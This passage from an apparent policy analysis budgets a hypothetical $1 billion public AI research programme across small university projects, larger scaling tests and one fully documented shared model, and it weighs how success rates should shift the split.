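Suppose a public funder has $1 billion to spend over four years, slightly less than the EU's firm commitment to the gigafactories. If the funder spent it all on a single model, it could pay for a final run of about $450 million and the experiments for it. That is 3% of the example project, so the funder can't compete at the frontier however it divides the budget. A more useful plan is to find improvements in small projects, test the best at a larger scale and train one model that everyone can study.

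| Use | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Small projects | 1,000 groups at $400,000 each | $400 million |
| Larger tests | 50 runs at $4.6 million each | $230 million |
| One shared model | $100 million final run, with 2.2 times that for all compute | $220 million |
| Engineers, data and support | | $150 million |

Each group gets $250,000 for a machine with eight H100s, at the 2024 price, and $150,000 to run it. Universities pay the researchers. Based on the timings in Khandelwal and colleagues' paper, the group could train the four smallest Pythia models in 23 days. Even at half that speed, it could test about eight methods a year at all four model sizes.

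At October 2026 rental prices, each of the larger tests costs as much as GPT-3 did but uses about 7.6 times as much compute. The shared model would use about 166 times GPT-3's compute, or 2.5 times GPT-4's. Researchers can download many open models for less than it would cost to train this one, so the funder should publish what companies usually withhold, including the training data, the logs and copies of the model from every stage of training.

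The division between small projects and larger tests depends on how often results from small models hold up at larger scale. If one group in 20 finds an improvement that looks good on its own models, and one in five of those holds up in a larger test, the programme gets 50 candidates and 10 confirmed improvements for $630 million, or $63 million each. An improvement that cut the cost of a single $13.8 billion run by 0.5 per cent would save more than that. But the saving would go to the company that pays for the run, and if that company would have found the same improvement six months later, the public programme has only made it available six months sooner.

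If one group in five found a good candidate, there would be 200 candidates but only enough money to test 50. The funder should then support about 480 groups and pay for 95 tests, which would give 19 confirmed improvements for the same $630 million. If only one group in 100 found a good candidate, each confirmed improvement would cost about $220 million, and the funder would do better to move money from the search for cheaper training to other research, such as safety or neglected languages.

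There would be no reason to fund the shared model if a company or charity released an equally good one with its data and logs. The $220 million could then pay for another 550 small projects. If companies stopped releasing open models, the shared model should get a larger share of the budget, because most university research on large models depends on having one to study. If the most important questions concern abilities that appear only in the largest systems, researchers won't be able to answer them with small grants or a $100 million training run. The funder would have to negotiate access to companies' own models, with enough freedom for researchers to examine them and publish what they find.
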